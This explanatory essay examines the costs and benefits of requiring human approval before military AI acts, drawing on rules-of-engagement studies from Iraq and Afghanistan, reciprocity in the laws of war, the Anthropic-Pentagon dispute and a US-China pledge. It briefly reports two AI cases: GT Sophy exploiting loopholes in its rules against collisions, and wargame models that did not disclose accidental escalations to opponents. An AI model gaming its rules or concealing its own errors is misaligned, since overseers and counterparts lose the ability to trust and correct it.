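An agent that must wait for human approval may miss its opportunity to act. Military writers distinguish three arrangements. A weapon with a human in the loop cannot act without a person's approval. A weapon with a human on the loop acts by itself while someone watches and can intervene, as the pilots aboard the AI-controlled X-62A can. A weapon with the human out of the loop selects and attacks targets without further control once someone activates it. *Warfare* (2026) describes the last two as differing mostly in degree, because people monitor and react much more slowly than the machine.

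Only the first arrangement delays every attack. Suppose a chance to act lasts m seconds on average, and is equally likely to end in the next second however long it has already lasted. Its duration then follows an exponential distribution, and an approval that takes d seconds loses

share of chances lost = 1 − e^(−d/m)

| Approval time | Chances last 30 seconds on average | Chances last 10 minutes on average |
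|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 28% | 1.7% |
| 1 minute | 86% | 9.5% |
| 5 minutes | Over 99% | 39% |

These figures are illustrative, not battlefield measurements, and they depend on the exponential assumption. If every chance lasted exactly 30 seconds, a 10-second approval would lose none of them and a 40-second approval would lose them all.

**What approval buys.** Suppose 10% of the targets that a system proposes are wrong, and a reviewer catches four-fifths of these without rejecting any correct ones. Count a correct strike as a gain of 1 and a wrong one as a loss of L. Without approval, each proposal is worth 0.9 − 0.1L on average. With approval, it is worth

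(0.9 − 0.02L) × e^(−d/m)

If approval takes 10 seconds and a chance to act lasts 30 seconds on average, requiring approval is worthwhile when L is above about 3. If the chance lasts 10 minutes on average, the threshold falls to about 0.2. An approval rule is therefore much easier to justify for a planned strike on a building than for shooting down an incoming missile, where there is less time to act and a mistake is less likely to kill civilians.

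Requiring human approval slows an agent down, and it prevents no mistakes if the reviewer approves everything. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) cites research showing that the effectiveness of human approval varies with workload, interface design, familiarity and time. It recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit proposals. It also recommends submitting harmless but incorrect proposals to test whether reviewers still notice mistakes. Armed forces could collect the same data, but there appear to be no published measurements of how long people take to approve military AI decisions, or of how many targets escape while they decide.

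The closest measured figure is the average of 29 minutes that Boboila and colleagues cite for network intruders to reach a second machine. If those times were exponentially distributed, 29% of intruders would reach a second machine during a ten-minute wait for approval.

Evidence from war itself is mostly testimony. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that Ukrainian commanders have called for more autonomous operations to match the speed of modern combat, and that one said their forces already carried out fully robotic operations without human intervention. Commanders evidently think the delay from human approval matters, but their requests do not measure how many opportunities forces would miss while waiting for it.

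Giving up human approval can also help commit leaders to carrying out their threats. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggest that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because leaders then have less control over whether to carry them out. This lack of control also makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

### Rules of engagement in Iraq and Afghanistan

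Rules of engagement set out when and how soldiers may use force. They are often stricter than the laws of war, which forbid attacks likely to harm civilians out of proportion to the expected military advantage. The added limits can prevent soldiers from attacking a target or expose them to more danger, but they can also affect how the local population treats them.

Condra and Shapiro studied this effect in Iraq in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012). They combined weekly records of insurgent attacks in 104 districts between 2004 and 2009 with data on civilian deaths from press, hospital and morgue reports. Because violent districts differ from peaceful ones in many ways, they compared weeks in which districts had seen similar levels and trends of attacks over the previous month or so. They then examined how attacks changed after US-led Coalition forces killed civilians.

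Each additional civilian death led to about 0.16 more insurgent attacks per 100,000 residents in the following week. The median incident killed two people, so in a district of average size it led to roughly 0.9 extra attacks. The increase lasted between two and five weeks. When insurgents killed civilians during their attacks, later attacks tended to fall, but the evidence for this is weaker.

Condra and Shapiro argue that residents changed how much they told the Coalition to punish whichever side had harmed them. The pattern of attacks supports this explanation. Roadside bombings and shootings, which neighbours can often warn about, increased after the Coalition killed civilians, but rocket and mortar attacks, which insurgents can launch from far away, did not.

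The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A second method, which relates weekly changes in attacks to earlier changes in deaths, gives an increase of only 0.0027 attacks per 100,000 residents for each death, about one-sixtieth of the estimate from the matched comparison. With the second method, the effect is clear only in districts with a mixed population, while in the matched comparison the effect also appears in Sunni districts.

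*Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) examines a change of rules in Afghanistan. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the commander of the NATO-led force ISAF, told his troops to limit air strikes and other heavy fire where civilians might be hurt. He acknowledged that this put soldiers at greater risk. The number of civilian casualties ISAF caused per combat incident fell by half, from about 0.04. The fall began in late May, before the written directive, so commanders' growing emphasis on civilian casualties probably contributed as well.

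Individual cases suggest that restraint can both help and hinder troops. In January 2010 a crowd in Helmand province threw bricks at a group of Marines because of a false rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran. The Marines held their fire, although their rules allowed them to respond with force. In the following months, their battalion was among the best at finding roadside bombs, largely thanks to tips from residents. In another case, gunmen in a thick-walled building seriously wounded an Army Ranger. Commanders refused his unit a missile strike and ordered it to withdraw. Felter and Shapiro acknowledge that the restrictions protected the Taliban as well as civilians.

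McChrystal's successor, General David Petraeus, revised the directive in July 2010. He gave the protection of troops and civilians equal moral weight and barred junior commanders from adding their own restrictions.

None of this settles whether the stricter rules weakened ISAF. Shapiro estimated that avoiding ten average civilian-casualty incidents in Helmand meant six fewer attacks and one fewer American casualty, according to RFE/RL. By that estimate, the rules reduced American casualties overall if missed air support and other risks caused less than one additional casualty for every ten incidents avoided. Felter and Shapiro report soldiers' complaints about those risks but don't quantify the risks. Felter had led the ISAF team that helped explain the policy to the troops, so the account is partly an insider's.

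The benefit is also specific to counterinsurgency, where soldiers depend on residents for information. Felter and Shapiro write that in a conventional war between states, civilian deaths do little to stop an army from massing its firepower and taking ground. A stricter rule may bring no military benefit in such a war, and the case for it has to be moral and legal.

### What changes when the soldier is a machine

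A soldier who waits to identify a target risks being killed, whereas an uncrewed vehicle that waits risks only equipment. Designers should therefore be able to give the vehicle a stricter rule without more soldiers being killed, unless soldiers nearby depend on it for protection. The Iraqi findings do not show how residents would react to deaths caused by a machine. They might blame the force that sent it just as much, or more if nobody seems to have made the decision.

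Machines may also handle vague rules worse than soldiers do. McChrystal wrote that he could not prescribe the right use of force for every situation and expected troops to follow his intent. The racing agent GT Sophy found loopholes in its designers' early rules against causing collisions. A military agent given a list of forbidden actions instead of "follow my intent" could find similar loopholes, with far more serious consequences.

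### Restraint that depends on the enemy

A rule's benefits may also offset its disadvantages if the enemy follows it in return. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, argues that warring states enforce these laws mainly through reciprocity, responding in kind to compliance and violations. Reciprocity is stronger when both sides have ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that ratify a treaty are more likely to obey it, while ratification makes no difference to the behaviour of other states.

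Morrow's book *Order within anarchy* adds that compliance depends on how much opportunity individuals have to break a rule, and that violations tend to occur early in a war. In Diplomacy, by contrast, the trained agents broke their contracts only when it was almost too late for anyone to punish them. The timing may differ because a war has no scheduled last turn and a surprise is most useful at the beginning.

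Reciprocity also requires the two sides to agree on what counts as a violation. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009) describes a 1942 Japanese law that treated air raids on Japan as breaches of international law, punishable by death or at least ten years in prison. Japan presented these punishments as enforcement, and a Japanese colonel later testified that the law was meant to prevent further raids. Japan's enemies regarded the punishments as crimes, and after the war a commission found the colonel and 24 other officers guilty of murdering prisoners of war and others.

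Software could make compliance more reliable, because a frightened or angry soldier has less scope to break a rule if the weapon blocks the forbidden action. But the enemy cannot see the software, and the side using it can change it overnight. An enemy may also mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. In 18 of Payne's 21 games, an accident made at least one action more extreme than a model had intended. The model responsible was notified and prompted to consider disclosing the accident, but no model told its opponent that the escalation was unintended. Opponents treated these accidents as deliberate aggression.

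### The dispute over military restrictions

Opponents of rules stricter than the laws of war argue that they handicap the side that accepts them. War on the Rocks summarises their claim that such rules cause hesitation, lead to soldiers' deaths and undermine the dominance that the US military needs to win a large war. It argues that abandoning these rules overlooks the greater danger to civilians when large forces fight in cities.

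Some commanders have also argued that winning quickly is more humane. Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* (2019) quotes General Townsend, a commander in the campaign against the Islamic State, as saying in 2017 that the best way to end the suffering in Mosul and Raqqa was to win there quickly. *The Human Factor* (2022) describes devastating civilian losses in the same campaign. A slower campaign with tighter rules might have killed fewer people in air strikes but left more people under Islamic State rule for longer, and nobody can observe that outcome.

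Supporters of restrictions reply that restraint preserves control and legitimacy, and maintains the enemy's reasons to hold back too. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* argues that rules gain force from each side's expectation that the other will follow them, as well as from their moral appeal. Soldiers who treat prisoners humanely do so partly because they want the world to see them as lawful and deserving of the same treatment.

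A related dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon reached the US courts in 2026. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

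Much of this dispute concerns who sets the limits. A military that writes its own rule can lift it in an emergency, but it may be unable to lift a supplier's rule in time. Commanders therefore have a reason to object even to a supplier's rule that would almost never restrict them.

**The United States and China.** A limit should be less of a handicap if both sides accept it. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, report that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

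A simple duel shows how an agreement by both sides to require human approval before firing could work, and why it might fail. Suppose two armed drones detect each other at the same moment, and the time each needs to get a shot is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 seconds. With no approval rule, each shoots first half the time. If only one needs a further 10 seconds for approval, its chance of shooting first falls to about 36%. If both need approval, the chance returns to 50%, so the rule disadvantages neither side. But a side that secretly skips approval raises its chance to 64%. The other side would find this hard to detect, because a drone waiting for human approval looks the same from outside as one waiting for any other reason.

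Rivals are much less tempted to cheat when decisions are slow. If each side needs an average of ten minutes instead of 30 seconds, skipping a 10-second approval raises the chance of acting first only from 50% to about 51%. On this reasoning, two rivals could more easily keep a promise to require human approval for a nuclear launch that leaders have minutes to consider than for a fight between drones.
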